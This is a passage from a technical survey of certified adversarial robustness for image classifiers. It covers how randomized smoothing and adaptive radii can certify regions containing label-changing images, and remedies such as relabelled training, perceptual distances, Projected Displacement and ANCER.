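On ImageNet, the certified radii in the table stop at 2, less than a ninth of the size of the goldfinch change and a fifteenth of the size that Gaziv and colleagues used. Better classifiers alone will not let smoothing certify radii that large. Sun and colleagues draw 10,000 noisy copies of each image and accept a 0.1% chance of error. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, the lower bound on the winning class's probability is 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2 times the standard deviation of the noise. Certifying a radius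 of 30 would therefore take noise with a standard deviation above 9, and no classifier could recognize a photograph under that much noise, because image values run only from 0 to 1.

On CIFAR-10, a certificate with an L_infinity radius of 8/255 can cover images whose true label has changed. So can an L_2 certificate with a radius of 1.74 or more, because an L_2 ball of that size contains the whole L_infinity ball.

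The overlap does not yet prove that any certificate is wrong. For digits, the certified accuracy and the share of relabelled images added up to more than 100%, so some digits had to be in both groups. For photographs, the sum is only 40.4% + 2.8%, so the two groups could be entirely separate. They may well be mostly separate, since the strongest available network failed on all 284 photographs, while the photographs that get certified tend to be easy ones. Certified accuracy at 8/255 would have to exceed 97.2% before the percentages alone were enough to prove an error.

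As with digits, an auditor can settle the question for a given network by running the verifier on the original photographs from which the deceptive images were made. A certificate proves an error only if the network and the people both labelled the original correctly and the people agree on the deceptive image's new class. Bartoldson and colleagues have published some of their attacked images as an online quiz and offer more on request.

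### Why these findings give only upper bounds

Every label change in the table gives only an upper bound on the label-change distance. A lower bound would require human labels for every image in the ball, which no experiment can collect.

The existing bounds are probably loose. AutoAttack searches for images that fool a network and changes human labels only incidentally. A search designed to change human labels would probably find more than 284 photographs at 8/255, as the person with the image editor did for digits. Gaziv and colleagues did try to change human labels, but they relied on networks that imitate human vision imperfectly. The networks they trained at an L_2 radius of 3 changed human labels more efficiently than those trained at 1 or 10, and a network that imitates human vision better might do so with an L_2 perturbation smaller than 30.

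An auditor can often tighten the bound for a single photograph. The auditor takes an image whose label has changed, moves every pixel value part of the way back towards the original, and asks new people to label the result. If the original perturbation had size 30 and people still see the new class at 60% of it, the bound falls to 18. Repeating this finds roughly where the label changes along that line, although another direction might reach a new class at a smaller distance.

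For the smallest radii, arithmetic is more reassuring than the human studies. An L_2 perturbation of size 2 on an ImageNet photograph could change every value by about one step on the 0–255 scale, which nobody would notice. It could instead change 16 values by half the full range, which affects about five of the 50,176 pixels. Between these extremes, it could add a faint pattern of about 15 steps to a patch 20 pixels wide. Such a patch could plausibly change the label only if the object was tiny or the photograph was close to the boundary between two classes.

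Photographs close to a boundary may be common on ImageNet. Many of its thousand classes can only be told apart by specialists, so Gaziv and colleagues merged some of them into nine broad categories. Their experiment measured how large a change is needed to turn an image from one broad category into another, such as a dog into a crab. But ImageNet certificates use the original thousand classes, and turning one breed of dog into a similar breed may take a far smaller change. An auditor looking for label changes at certified ImageNet radii should start with pairs of similar breeds, and will need labellers who can tell them apart.

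## Changing the radius or the training data

The easiest response to label changes inside certified balls is to claim a smaller radius. This takes no retraining, because a proof that a prediction stays constant within 0.4 of a digit also covers every smaller distance. If an auditor has found a label-changing image at distance 0.35, the developer can report a radius of 0.3, and the image no longer contradicts the certificate. But the network is unchanged and still misclassifies the image.

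Training at a smaller radius changes the classifier and usually improves clean accuracy. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, trained CIFAR-10 networks at several radii. With its own method, clean accuracy was 67.7% at a training radius of 16/255, 79.9% at 8/255 and 87.9% at 4/255. Accuracy under a PGD attack also rose, from 27.1% to 48.6% to 66.9%, but each network was apparently attacked at its own training radius, so the attacks became weaker as the radius shrank.

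However, even a small training radius does not remove obstinate errors, as Tramèr and colleagues found for digits. The training radius may also be larger than the published one. Kaulen and colleagues note that certified training can work better at a larger radius than the one used for evaluation, and they tune the ratio between the two. An auditor should therefore ask for both radii.

### A separate radius for each input

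A single radius for all inputs has to be small enough for the input closest to another class. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, with class A at 0 and 10 and class B at 2. The balls around 0 and 2 overlap if the shared radius is above 1, but the input at 10 could safely have a radius of almost 4.

*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* replaces the balls with regions that adapt to the data. The region around x contains every point closer to x than to any input that the Bayes optimal classifier labels differently or cannot decide. In the example, the region around 0 is everything below 1, and the region around 10 is everything above 6. A classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest data is constant on each region and is as accurate as the Bayes optimal classifier. The paper proves that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger regions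 around every input.

Ordinary nearest-neighbour voting approaches this ideal as the training set grows, provided that the number of voting neighbours grows faster than the logarithm of the number of training examples and their share of the training set shrinks to zero. With fewer voters, it can fail even when its standard accuracy approaches the best possible, because it has to be right throughout each region, not just on typical inputs.

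These regions depend on the data and the norm, not on human labels for images outside the data. The theory's ideal classifier therefore has the same fault as the one Yang and colleagues constructed. Around many MNIST digits, it gives the digit's label even to some images that people would label differently.

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, set the radii during training instead. After a few epochs at a fixed radius, the program attacks each training image at slightly more than its current radius. If the network still gives the right label, the program raises the radius. Otherwise, it attacks again at the current radius and lowers the radius if that attack also succeeds. It smooths these changes so that each radius moves only a little per epoch.

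On CIFAR-10, this raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 83.2% to 87.3%, while its accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255 fell only from 42.4% to 41.2%. On ImageNet, the baseline was a ResNet-50 trained at a fixed 16/255. Each attack there pushed the image towards one randomly chosen class, which is easier to resist than an attack that may aim for any class.

| Attack radius | Fixed radius of 16/255 | Radius set per image |
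|---|---|---|
| No attack | 51.0% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 61.5% |
| 8/255 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 12/255 | 44.7% | 39.9% |
| 16/255 | 35.8% | 22.7% |

Training the adaptive ResNet-50 took 92 hours on 64 graphics processors. The gains at small radii come with a loss of 13 points at 16/255. Some of that loss may be harmless, because the test counts the original label as correct even where people would label the perturbed input differently. Nobody collected the human labels needed to check this.

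The main weakness here is that the network's mistakes determine each radius. A successful attack changes the prediction, which may be a fickle error or a correct response to a new true label. An unsuccessful attack raises the radius even if the prediction should have changed, so the rule could give the largest radii to the images on which the network is already too invariant. On CIFAR-10 the average radius settled at about 11/255, above the usual 8/255.

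Balaji and colleagues show that images with small radii tend to look ambiguous, and that some of these visibly change class at 16/255. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a visual check of selected images. A related method, MMA, bases each radius on the shortest perturbation that fools the network. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that MMA did not beat standard adversarial training under AutoAttack, a test that Balaji and colleagues did not run.

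Recent successors still set radii without human judgments of where the label changes. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) sets each image's budget by ranking the network's confidence, and softens the training labels. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) sets a radius for each class to offset the imbalance between common and rare classes. A developer who wants radii consistent with human labels could instead search for label changes in each class, as in the audit of digits, and keep each class's radius below the distances found.

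That approach works for a labelled test set, but in deployment nobody has searched the ball around a new image. The image's contrast may help to choose a radius. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* shows examples from CIFAR-10 and SVHN where low-contrast images take on a new class at radii that leave high-contrast images recognizable. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with illustrations, and a safe rule would need human labels across the whole range of contrast.

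### Keeping the certificate valid

Layer-by-layer bounds work on one input at a time, so a developer can use a different epsilon for each without any new theory. Randomized smoothing needs more care if the noise level also varies, because its proof compares the votes at x and x + delta under the same noise. If the attacked image receives a different noise level, a different smoothed classifier labels it and the proof no longer applies. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that existing input-dependent methods may be unsound for this reason. In *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024), choosing the noise per image helped when the attacker did not target the noise selector.

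Sun and colleagues solve this problem by certifying the selector too. One smoothed network chooses the noise level and a second classifies the image with it. For example, if the choice is provably constant within 0.8 of the image and the class within 1.2, the final radius is the smaller value, 0.8. The error probabilities of the two steps add up, so each step is allowed half of the total. The method takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was a relative 15.6% higher than that of earlier input-dependent methods at a radius of 0.5, and 20% higher at 0.75.

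However, the selector learns to pick the noise level with the largest certified radius. This makes the certificate sound but does not keep its radius within the distance at which the true label changes.

### What even the best radius leaves out

Even if we knew the exact label-change distance of every digit and certified each one just below it, the certificate would not cover the same digit moved one pixel to the side. Pixels at the edge of a stroke go from nearly black to nearly white, so the L_infinity size of the change is close to 1, although people still read the same digit. The label-change distance is below 0.4 for most digits, so no correct radius for them can cover the shift.

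Photographs have the same problem, as the random noise on the goldfinch picture showed. Choosing the best radius for each input can prevent certificates from covering wrong answers, but protecting against these more distant changes requires a different method.

### Adding changes known to keep the label

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, with the original labels, to teach the classifier to ignore the alterations. It can also stop the classifier from relying on an overly robust feature. In the model described earlier, sign(x_2) matches the label on about 95% of the sanitised data. If a developer adds copies in which every feature except x_1 is random, sign(x_2) matches the label on only half of the copies, and only x_1 still predicts the label.

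Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST with small rotations and shifts. For each training digit, they applied ten random combinations of the two, ran a 40-step PGD attack on each result and trained the network on the strongest adversarial example. This takes about ten times as much attack computation as ordinary adversarial training. For radii of 0.25 and above, training converged only if the radius started at 0.2 and increased in steps.

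Accuracy under the combined attack fell as the radius grew, as Tramèr and colleagues had expected. To resist the attack at a large radius, a network has to give the old label to digits that people would relabel. So if a network reaches high robust accuracy at some radius only when its training data lacks the variety that augmentation adds, the radius may be too large.

On label-changing digits at a radius of 0.4, the augmented networks agreed with people more often than networks trained without augmentation, but the augmented networks trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network. The improvement may be smaller on other label changes, because the program that made the test digits used rotations and shifts as well.

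The choice of transformations probably explains part of the remaining gap. Rotating or shifting a digit hardly affects the number of bright pixels, one of the overly robust features in MNIST. Varying stroke thickness and digit size would weaken that feature more directly. But a developer has to know which features to randomize, and nobody has a complete list for photographs.

A verifier can still certify a network trained on augmented data for a norm ball, but the certificate does not cover the rotations and shifts. The experiment measured robustness only with attacks.

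### Training on digits that people have relabelled

Augmentation trains a network to ignore certain changes to an image. A developer can also train it to respond to changes that alter the true label, by including the changed images with their new labels. Rauter and colleagues tested this by training on their 500 relabelled digits from the search program, using the most common human answer as each digit's label.

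The researchers compared several orders of training. The table gives accuracy on unmodified digits, on 100 digits under a PGD attack at 0.3, and on 100 hand-altered digits scored against human labels.

| Training | Unmodified | PGD attack (fickle errors) | Hand-altered (obstinate errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Standard, then relabelled digits | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
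| Perturbation-trained | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Perturbation-trained, then relabelled digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Standard, then both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

When training ended with the relabelled digits, the network lost much of its protection against PGD. Mixing relabelled and perturbed digits in every round worked better. Compared with perturbation training alone, the mixture lost about 10 points under attack and gained 13 on the hand-altered digits, though it never matched the standard network on the latter.

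Rauter and colleagues calculated when this compromise is worthwhile. If a share s of the attacks are label-changing and the rest are PGD attacks, the mixed network's accuracy is s × 71% + (1 − s) × 79%. It is the most accurate of the options they compared when s is between 0.43 and 0.90. Below that range, perturbation training alone does better, and above it, standard training does.

Tramèr and colleagues altered 50 digits by hand at 0.3 and 50 at 0.4. If these are the 100 test digits used in the last column, about 43 of them had not clearly acquired a new label, so a network that always gave the original label would score about 43%. The perturbation-trained network scores only 15 points higher. Each score also has a standard error of 4 or 5 points because it comes from 100 digits, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact differences.

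Training was also unstable. After 923 rounds the mixed network briefly reached 87% under attack and 76% on the hand-altered digits, better than its final result. The researchers apparently noticed this peak on the test digits, so a developer who stops early should use separate data to decide when.

When the standard network trained on 500 digits with the search program's labels instead, its accuracy on unmodified digits fell to 7.9%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The perturbation-trained network kept 92.0% accuracy on unmodified digits but fell to 17.4% under attack and 28.0% on the hand-altered digits.

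Rauter and colleagues say the program uses the label of the "starting input", which could mean the digit being altered or the image of another class used to alter it. The collapse fits the second meaning better. The program often fails to change what people see, so with that meaning, a digit that still looks like a 3 would enter the training set labeled as a 5. A network trained on such examples will start to classify ordinary 3s as 5s. Human labels avoid the problem because people give a failed alteration its old label.

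Five hundred examples from one program are a small test, and Rauter and colleagues call for larger sets, other networks and other datasets. Their networks have no certificates. If a network learns to classify both the original digit and a relabelled version correctly, no certificate can cover both, so this training should lower certified accuracy at large radii. That drop is desirable for an auditor, provided the lost certificates are the ones that covered label changes.

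### Oracle-aligned training at large radii

Adversarial training produces new perturbations in every round, faster than people can label them. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* therefore constructs perturbations of each kind without human labels. Its method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, is meant for radii such as 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where attacks change the true class of some images but not others. Raising the radius of standard PGD training from 8/255 to 16/255 cut clean accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9%. The paper attributes this drop to images such as a frog that now looks partly like a deer but must still be classified as a frog.

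The radius grows from 4/255 to 16/255 during training. Up to 12/255, the method uses ordinary adversarial training, on the assumption that perturbations of this size do not change the true label. The human study of CIFAR-10 at 8/255 contradicts this assumption for some images. Beyond 12/255, the method alternates between two kinds of perturbation.

- For perturbations likely to change the label, it runs an attack out to a radius of at least 16/255 and clips the result to the current radius. The target for the clipped image is a mixture of the network's predictions for the clean image and for the unclipped one. Suppose the network gives the clean image a 90% probability of being a frog and the unclipped one 20%. With a weight of 0.75 on the clean prediction, the target is 72.5% frog.
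- For perturbations likely to keep the label, the attack maximizes the classification error minus a penalty for looking different from the original. LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity, supplies the penalty. The target is the network's prediction for the clean image.

Attacks on a robust network tend to add features of another class, so the network's prediction for the unclipped image serves as a substitute for the human label. This substitute fails where it is most needed, because an over-robust network may still predict "frog" when people see a deer, and the mixed target then reinforces the mistake.

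With a WideResNet-34-10, the method had a clean accuracy of 85.3%, the same as AWP, the leading comparable defence. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 58.0%, compared with 56.2% for AWP. At 16/255, under two attacks that tend to preserve the label, its accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 30.9% for AWP. Training a smaller network took a little over seven hours on one graphics processor, about as long as with AWP.

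The paper also removed the two new components from that smaller network, a ResNet-18. The middle column below shows results under GAMA, an attack that follows the network's gradients, and the last column shows results under Square, which searches at random.

| Version | Clean | GAMA, 8/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.2% | 51.4% | 31.2% |
| Without the similarity penalty | 78.5% | 50.6% | 31.4% |
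| Without the mixed target | 79.3% | 50.6% | 31.2% |
| Without either | 77.2% | 50.5% | 32.0% |

Together, the two components raise clean accuracy by 3 points and lower accuracy under the larger attack by less than 1 point. They clearly reduce the damage from training at a large radius, but it is unknown whether they reduce obstinate errors. One of the paper's ideal goals is for the model to follow the human label on images whose label has changed, but the paper doesn't measure this because such labels are hard to obtain. All its robustness scores use the original labels. The scores also come from attacks, so the method offers no certificate.

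### Penalizing label information that the network discards

Independence cross-entropy, an earlier loss function from Jacobsen and three other researchers, is designed to prevent excessive invariance without label-changing examples. It uses an invertible network, which keeps all the information in the image, and splits the output into a part that determines the class and a part that the classifier ignores. A second classifier is trained to predict the label from the ignored part. The main network is trained to classify correctly while making the second classifier fail, which forces information about the label into the part that determines the class.

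In the model of overly robust features, this loss would penalize sign(x_2) because it ignores x_1, from which the second classifier could predict the label perfectly. But the weak features also carry some information about the label, and the loss trains the network to use that information too. Small changes to many weak features can then mislead the classifier, so using this loss to reduce obstinate errors might create fickle ones.

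Rauter and colleagues note that the inventors did not report robustness to fickle examples, so that possibility remains open. Tramèr and colleagues add that the original work considered changes of any size that leave a network's internal features the same. Robustness to such changes does not show how often a classifier is wrong within a particular norm ball, and the loss provides no certificate.

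### Choosing a remedy

A developer can combine the remedies, but has to run the verifier again after retraining the network. Which remedy to try first depends on what the audit found and whether the application needs a proof.

| Situation | Remedy to try | Main cost | Effect on certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates cover known label-changing images | Report a smaller radius | Less protection, and the network's errors remain | Valid immediately at the smaller radius |
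| Some classes change label much sooner than others | Set a radius for each class from human labels | A search and human labels for every class | Valid with layer-by-layer bounds; smoothing with variable noise must also certify the noise level |
| Harmless changes such as shifts fool the network | Augment the training data with those changes | About ten times the attack computation in the MNIST experiment | Possible for the norm ball, but not for the shifts |
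| Obstinate errors matter about as much as fickle ones | Train on attacked and human-relabelled images together | Human labels, and some accuracy under attack | Untested; a correct network loses those that cover a label change |
| Attacks beyond the usual radius matter and no proof is necessary | Oracle-aligned training | Little extra time, but obstinate errors still need a separate test | None provided |
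| No label-changing examples are available for training | Independence cross-entropy, as an experiment | An invertible network and an unknown effect on fickle errors | None provided |

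## Replacing the norm with another measure of change

Any single radius can be too large in some directions and too small in others, so several research groups have changed the shape of the set of input changes under which a classifier must give the same answer. Ideally, this set would exclude even small changes that alter the true label and include even large changes that don't. Some proposals measure distance with a neural network, and others stretch the ball along directions that seem not to affect the label. Only one comes with a proof that no change in its set alters the true label, and computing that set requires the true labels.

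### Distances computed from a network's features

An image classifier turns a photograph into many intermediate numbers, called features, before it arrives at a class. LPIPS, which oracle-aligned training uses as a penalty, compares the features of two images instead of their pixels. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it from a network whose layers each produce a list of features at every position in the image. They scale each list to length 1, divide it by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and join all the lists into one long vector, phi(x). The distance is then

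d(x1, x2) = |phi(x1) − phi(x2)|,

the straight-line length of the difference.

DreamSim, a later measure, joins the outputs of three large pretrained networks into one vector per image and defines the distance between two images as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Its developers tuned it on the choices of people who saw a reference image with two variations and picked the variation that looked more like the reference. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamSim agrees with 96.2% of these choices.

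Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS on attacked photographs. Online workers saw an original and an altered version for one second each, then said whether they were the same or different. They gave about 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. With features from AlexNet, an early image classifier, the average LPIPS distance of an attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. Even an untrained network matched people's answers better than the L_2 norm did, so part of the advantage probably comes from comparing local patterns instead of single pixels.

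The workers judged whether they could see a change, not whether they would label the image differently. Heavy noise on a photograph of a goldfinch is easy to see, but the bird is still a goldfinch. A set of images that look the same as the original should contain very few whose label has changed, but it leaves out every image with a visible change that keeps the label.

For changes that are hard to see, LPIPS has a practical advantage over norms. It gives similar distances to different kinds of attack that are about equally visible, so one radius can cover several kinds. Laidlaw and colleagues trained networks on perturbations within an LPIPS bound, using 100 ImageNet classes. They tried five attacks on each image: L_infinity, L_2, JPEG compression, spatial distortion and recolouring. The best network classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five, compared with 12.3% after L_2 training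 and 0.5% after L_infinity training. However, an attack that searched directly for perturbations within the LPIPS bound reduced the best network's accuracy to 2.4%, and the method provides no certificate.

### Feature distances can be too large or too small

An attacker can fool a learned distance in the same way they can fool a classifier. Ghazanfari and colleagues added perturbations of L_2 size 2 to the reference images, about 1.3 steps per colour value on a 0–255 scale for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. DreamSim's agreement with the human choices fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. They also searched for perturbations of size 1 that moved an image's features as far as possible. Over 500 ImageNet photographs, the average DreamSim distance between the original and the attacked version was about 0.6. Muthukumar and colleagues report a distance of 0.64 for a change that turns a photograph of a lionfish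 into one of another class. A DreamSim ball large enough to include most of the attacked photographs, whose changes are nearly invisible, could therefore also include photographs of other classes.

A feature distance can also be too small, because changing a property of the image adds no distance if the network's features are insensitive to it. In the extreme case of the classifier that rounds every pixel, a distance computed from its later layers would be zero between any two digits that rounding makes identical. One version of Laidlaw and colleagues' training method computes LPIPS from the network being trained. If that network becomes less sensitive to a property that matters to people, the permitted set grows to include larger changes in that property, and training then pushes the network to become even less sensitive to it.

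*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) gives evidence that an image's features can stay close to the original's while the image changes beyond recognition. The attack changes an image by at least a chosen L_2 distance while keeping the network's answer at the original image's correct label. On CIFAR-10, the network kept the original label on every image tested, with almost full confidence. Five people labelled some of these images in a pilot study.

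| L_2 size of the change | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who gave the original label, attacked images | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
| People who gave the original label, random noise of the same size | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 5% |

The study has only 260 answers, so the individual percentages are rough. At size 16, people answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time, so most of these images have no valid class and do not count towards the label-change distance. They still show that a network can keep its prediction on images that people can no longer classify. Adversarial training did not help, since a network that withstood ordinary attacks on 45% of images still kept its prediction on all of Borji's images.

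A detector measured how far an image's features were from those typical of its class, and it flagged all the attacked images. Borji then added this feature distance to the attack's objective. At an L_2 size of 12, the detector flagged none of the new images, and the network still gave at least 99% of them the original label. LPIPS may be harder to fool because it compares more layers and measures distance from the original image, but a small feature distance is not enough to establish that two images look alike.

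The bottom row of the table also shows a harmless change that norm certificates rarely cover. People recognized images with random noise of size 2.5 almost as often as clean ones, while the best smoothing classifier described earlier certifies only 6.7% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2.

### Projected Displacement

Muthukumar and colleagues propose Projected Displacement (PD), a measure that does not need a trained network. PD scores a perturbation by how far it moves the input towards another class, relative to the distance at which the label changes.

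A direction u is a list of numbers with L_2 length 1. It is unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the true label. Let g(x, u) be the distance one can move along u before the label first changes. The perturbation's displacement along u is the dot product delta · u, the sum of the products of matching entries. The score is then

PD(x, delta) = the largest value of max(delta · u, 0) / g(x, u) over all unsafe directions u.

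If x + delta has a different true label from x, delta points in an unsafe direction and goes past the point where the label changes, so its score is above 1. Perturbations that score at most 1 therefore never change the true label of any input, which is the core of Theorem 1 of Muthukumar and colleagues. A classifier that changes its answer within this set of perturbations around an input must be wrong somewhere in the set, so requiring robustness there never conflicts with requiring correct answers.

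Computing the exact score requires the true label at every point along each direction, which nobody has for photographs. Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the score from training images. They store 50 images of each class, chosen to differ from one another, and treat the direction from x to each stored image of another class as unsafe. They assume that the label changes halfway to the stored image, so g(x, u) is half that distance. For the thousand classes of ImageNet, this gives almost 50,000 directions for each x and requires storing about 7.5 billion numbers.

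The estimated set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted perturbations stays inside it. Each direction u excludes all perturbations beyond a flat boundary, where delta · u equals g(x, u), and the region left after such exclusions is always convex. The score grows in proportion to the perturbation, so an attack program can reduce a score of 2 to 1 by halving the perturbation. DreamSim's sets are not convex, which makes them harder to search.

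### An example with two stored images

In the earlier task, the true label is positive if the first coordinate is above zero. Suppose x is (0.5, 0) and the training data contains two negative points.

- (−1.5, 0) lies at distance 2 from x, in the direction (−1, 0), so the estimated g is 1.
- (−0.1, 0.8) lies at distance 1 from x, in the direction (−0.6, 0.8), so the estimated g is 0.5.

Moving x to (−0.1, 0) perturbs it by (−0.6, 0). The displacement along (−1, 0) is 0.6, and 0.6/1 = 0.6. The displacement along (−0.6, 0.8) is 0.36, and 0.36/0.5 = 0.72. The score is the larger value, 0.72.

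For this task, the exact score is the L_2 length of the perturbation minus the change in the first coordinate. The table compares it with the estimate.

| Changed input | True label | Exact score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0) | positive | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 3) | positive | 3 | 4.8 |
| (0.5, −3) | positive | 3 | 0 |
| (−0.1, 0) | negative | 1.2 | 0.72 |

The estimate permits the label change in the last row because the label changes at distance 0.5 along (−1, 0), not at 1. It also treats two equally harmless moves very differently, because one stored negative point happens to lie above x and none lies below.

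The exact score never makes the dangerous kind of mistake, but it rates the harmless move to (0.5, 3) as worse than the label change. Along the diagonal that runs up and to the left, the boundary is 0.71 away, and an upward move of 3 has a displacement of 2.12. Dividing the displacement by the distance gives a score of 3. PD is therefore misaligned with the oracle even with perfect knowledge of the labels. It still improves on a ball, since the largest L_2 ball around x with only positive inputs has radius 0.5, while the exact PD set extends one unit up and down and without limit to the right.

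### What the photograph experiments test

To test PD on ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues used 30 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at five strengths each. They assumed that these corruptions keep the true label. For changes that alter the label, they used the full difference between two photographs of different classes, which turns one photograph into the other. A single threshold on PD or DreamSim could exclude these replacements and still permit most corruptions, but no threshold on the L_infinity norm could.

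The table gives their scores for the photograph of a lionfish, with each corruption at its full strength in the standard benchmark.

| Change | L_infinity | DreamSim | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by another class | 0.90 | 0.64 | 3.30 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
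| Fog | 0.61 | 0.49 | 1.87 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 0.53 | 2.53 |

PD handles noise and blur well, but it scores brightness, fog and snow above 1. Muthukumar and colleagues observe that strong weather effects remove much of the information in an image, but nobody asked people to label the images. Lost information is a less convincing explanation for brightness, which DreamSim scores low. PD's straight-line geometry is a more likely cause, because brightening every pixel also moves an image towards any bright photograph of another class.

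Replacing a whole photograph is also the easiest label change to detect. If the new photograph is one of the stored images, its score is at least 2 by construction. Smaller label changes are harder to detect because a perturbation's displacement along any direction is at most its L_2 length, so a perturbation shorter than every g must score below 1. The estimated set therefore contains an L_2 ball whose radius is half the distance to the nearest stored image of another class.

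The perturbation that turned a goldfinch into a pineapple had size 19. PD would allow it unless a stored image of another class lay within 38 of the original, which is an average difference of about 25 steps per colour value. Unrelated photographs usually differ by more than that. PD therefore has the same weakness as the ideal classifier of Yang and colleagues, because both use the distance between collected images as a guide to the distance between classes.

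In the last experiment, Muthukumar and colleagues attacked six leading robust ImageNet classifiers with AutoAttack at an L_infinity radius of 16/255, then reduced each perturbation until its PD score was also at most 16/255. The accuracy of the best classifier rose from 25% to 32%, and that of the worst from 4% to 17%. The other four gained 8 to 10 points.

The researchers interpret these gains as a sign that PD had excluded unsafe perturbations. But a weaker attack would raise accuracy even if none of the original perturbations had changed a label. The PD limit of 16/255 is about 0.06, far below the score of 1 meant to mark a label change. The attack also did not account for PD during its search, and the paper notes that an adapted attack often gives a lower and more accurate figure.

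PD has no certificate yet. At a threshold of 1, a certificate would have to cover the L_2 ball just described, whose radius is probably far above the 2 or 3 that current methods reach on ImageNet. Computing the score also requires the label of x, to determine which stored images belong to another class, and a deployed system does not have that label.

### Proofs about a learned distance

LipSim makes a learned distance hard to attack. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a Lipschitz network, whose layers cannot enlarge a perturbation, to imitate DreamSim's features. They scaled the network's output to length 1 and proved that an L_2 perturbation of size s changes the LipSim distance between two images by at most s.

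They also certify which of two variations is closer to a reference image. The certified radius is the gap between the two distances divided by the distance between the variations' features. If the variations are at distances 0.3 and 0.5 from the reference, and their features are 0.8 apart, the same variation stays closer under any change to the reference of up to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

The most robust version of LipSim agrees with 82.9% of human choices, compared with 96.2% for DreamSim. Its choice is both correct and certified in 66.4% of cases at an L_2 radius of 36/255 and in 23.5% at 108/255. Under an attack of size 2, a less strictly trained version of LipSim agreed with 72.2% of human choices, while DreamSim's agreement fell to 0.9%.

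These proofs concern the stability of a distance and do not involve class labels. They also do not establish that the distance agrees with human judgement. Ghazanfari and colleagues measured that agreement only on a test set.

A developer could go further and certify a classifier over a whole LipSim ball, provided the classifier takes only LipSim's features as input. If its final layer also never enlarges a change in its input, a lead of m between the top two scores guarantees the same answer for every image at a LipSim distance below m²/4. A lead of 0.6 gives 0.09. But this ball includes every image whose features are nearly the same, even if people would label it differently. The proof is easy because the classifier and the distance are insensitive to the same differences between images, which is also why the 0-1 distance in Lemma 4 is easy to define.

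### Stretching the certified region

Randomized smoothing can certify an elongated region if it adds more noise to some pixels than to others. Let sigma_i be the standard deviation of the noise on pixel i. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, prove that the prediction stays the same for every perturbation with

√((delta_1/sigma_1)² + … + (delta_n/sigma_n)²) ≤ (1/2)(Phi^-1(pA) − Phi^-1(pB)).

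This region is an ellipsoid that extends farthest where the noise is strongest. In the two-coordinate task, suppose we smooth the perfect classifier at (0.5, 0) with noise of 0.2 on the first coordinate and 2 on the second. A noisy copy gets a different label only if the first coordinate falls by more than 0.5, or 2.5 standard deviations. The right-hand side is therefore 2.5, so the region extends 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 along the first coordinate and 2 × 2.5 = 5 along the second. It stops exactly at the true boundary and still covers (0.5, 3), a point that no correct ball around (0.5, 0) could cover.

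The result depends on choosing the right noise. ANCER chooses it separately for each input, maximizing the volume of the certified region while requiring that the region contain the best ball an earlier method found. Eiras and colleagues call this region "safe", by which they mean only that the prediction is constant there.

Maximizing the volume of the certified region can make the misalignment worse when the classifier is over-robust. In the model of overly robust features, the classifier sign(x_2) ignores x_1, which alone determines the true label. Noise on x_1 does not affect the votes, so the volume keeps growing as that noise increases, and the region extends farthest along x_1, across the true boundary.

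ANCER also raises ordinary certified accuracy. For networks trained with the method of Cohen and colleagues, accuracy rose from 51% to 77% on CIFAR-10 at an L_2 radius of 0.5, and from 41% to 62% on ImageNet at a radius of 1. These figures count only the largest ball inside each ellipsoid. Because the noise depends on the input, the system has to store every region it has certified and check new ones for overlap. Certifying an ImageNet photograph took 147 seconds, compared with 110 for fixed noise.

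*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* extends this approach to other norms and kinds of noise, and reports relative gains in certified accuracy of up to 182.6% at large radii. The noise pattern can be fixed, learned for the whole dataset, or computed for each image. The per-image version computes the noise from the clean image, so its proof does not cover a deployed system that receives only the attacked image. The other two versions avoid this problem because they use the same noise for every input.

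The fixed pattern adds less noise at the centre of the image than at the edges, on the assumption that the centre matters more. A developer could instead rely on human judgements, adding strong noise only to pixels where a search has found no label changes. Separate noise levels for each pixel still cannot describe a pattern such as a shifted digit. The theorem also allows correlated noise, which could describe some patterns, but the full covariance matrix for an ImageNet photograph would have about 23 billion entries.

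### Certifying a named transformation

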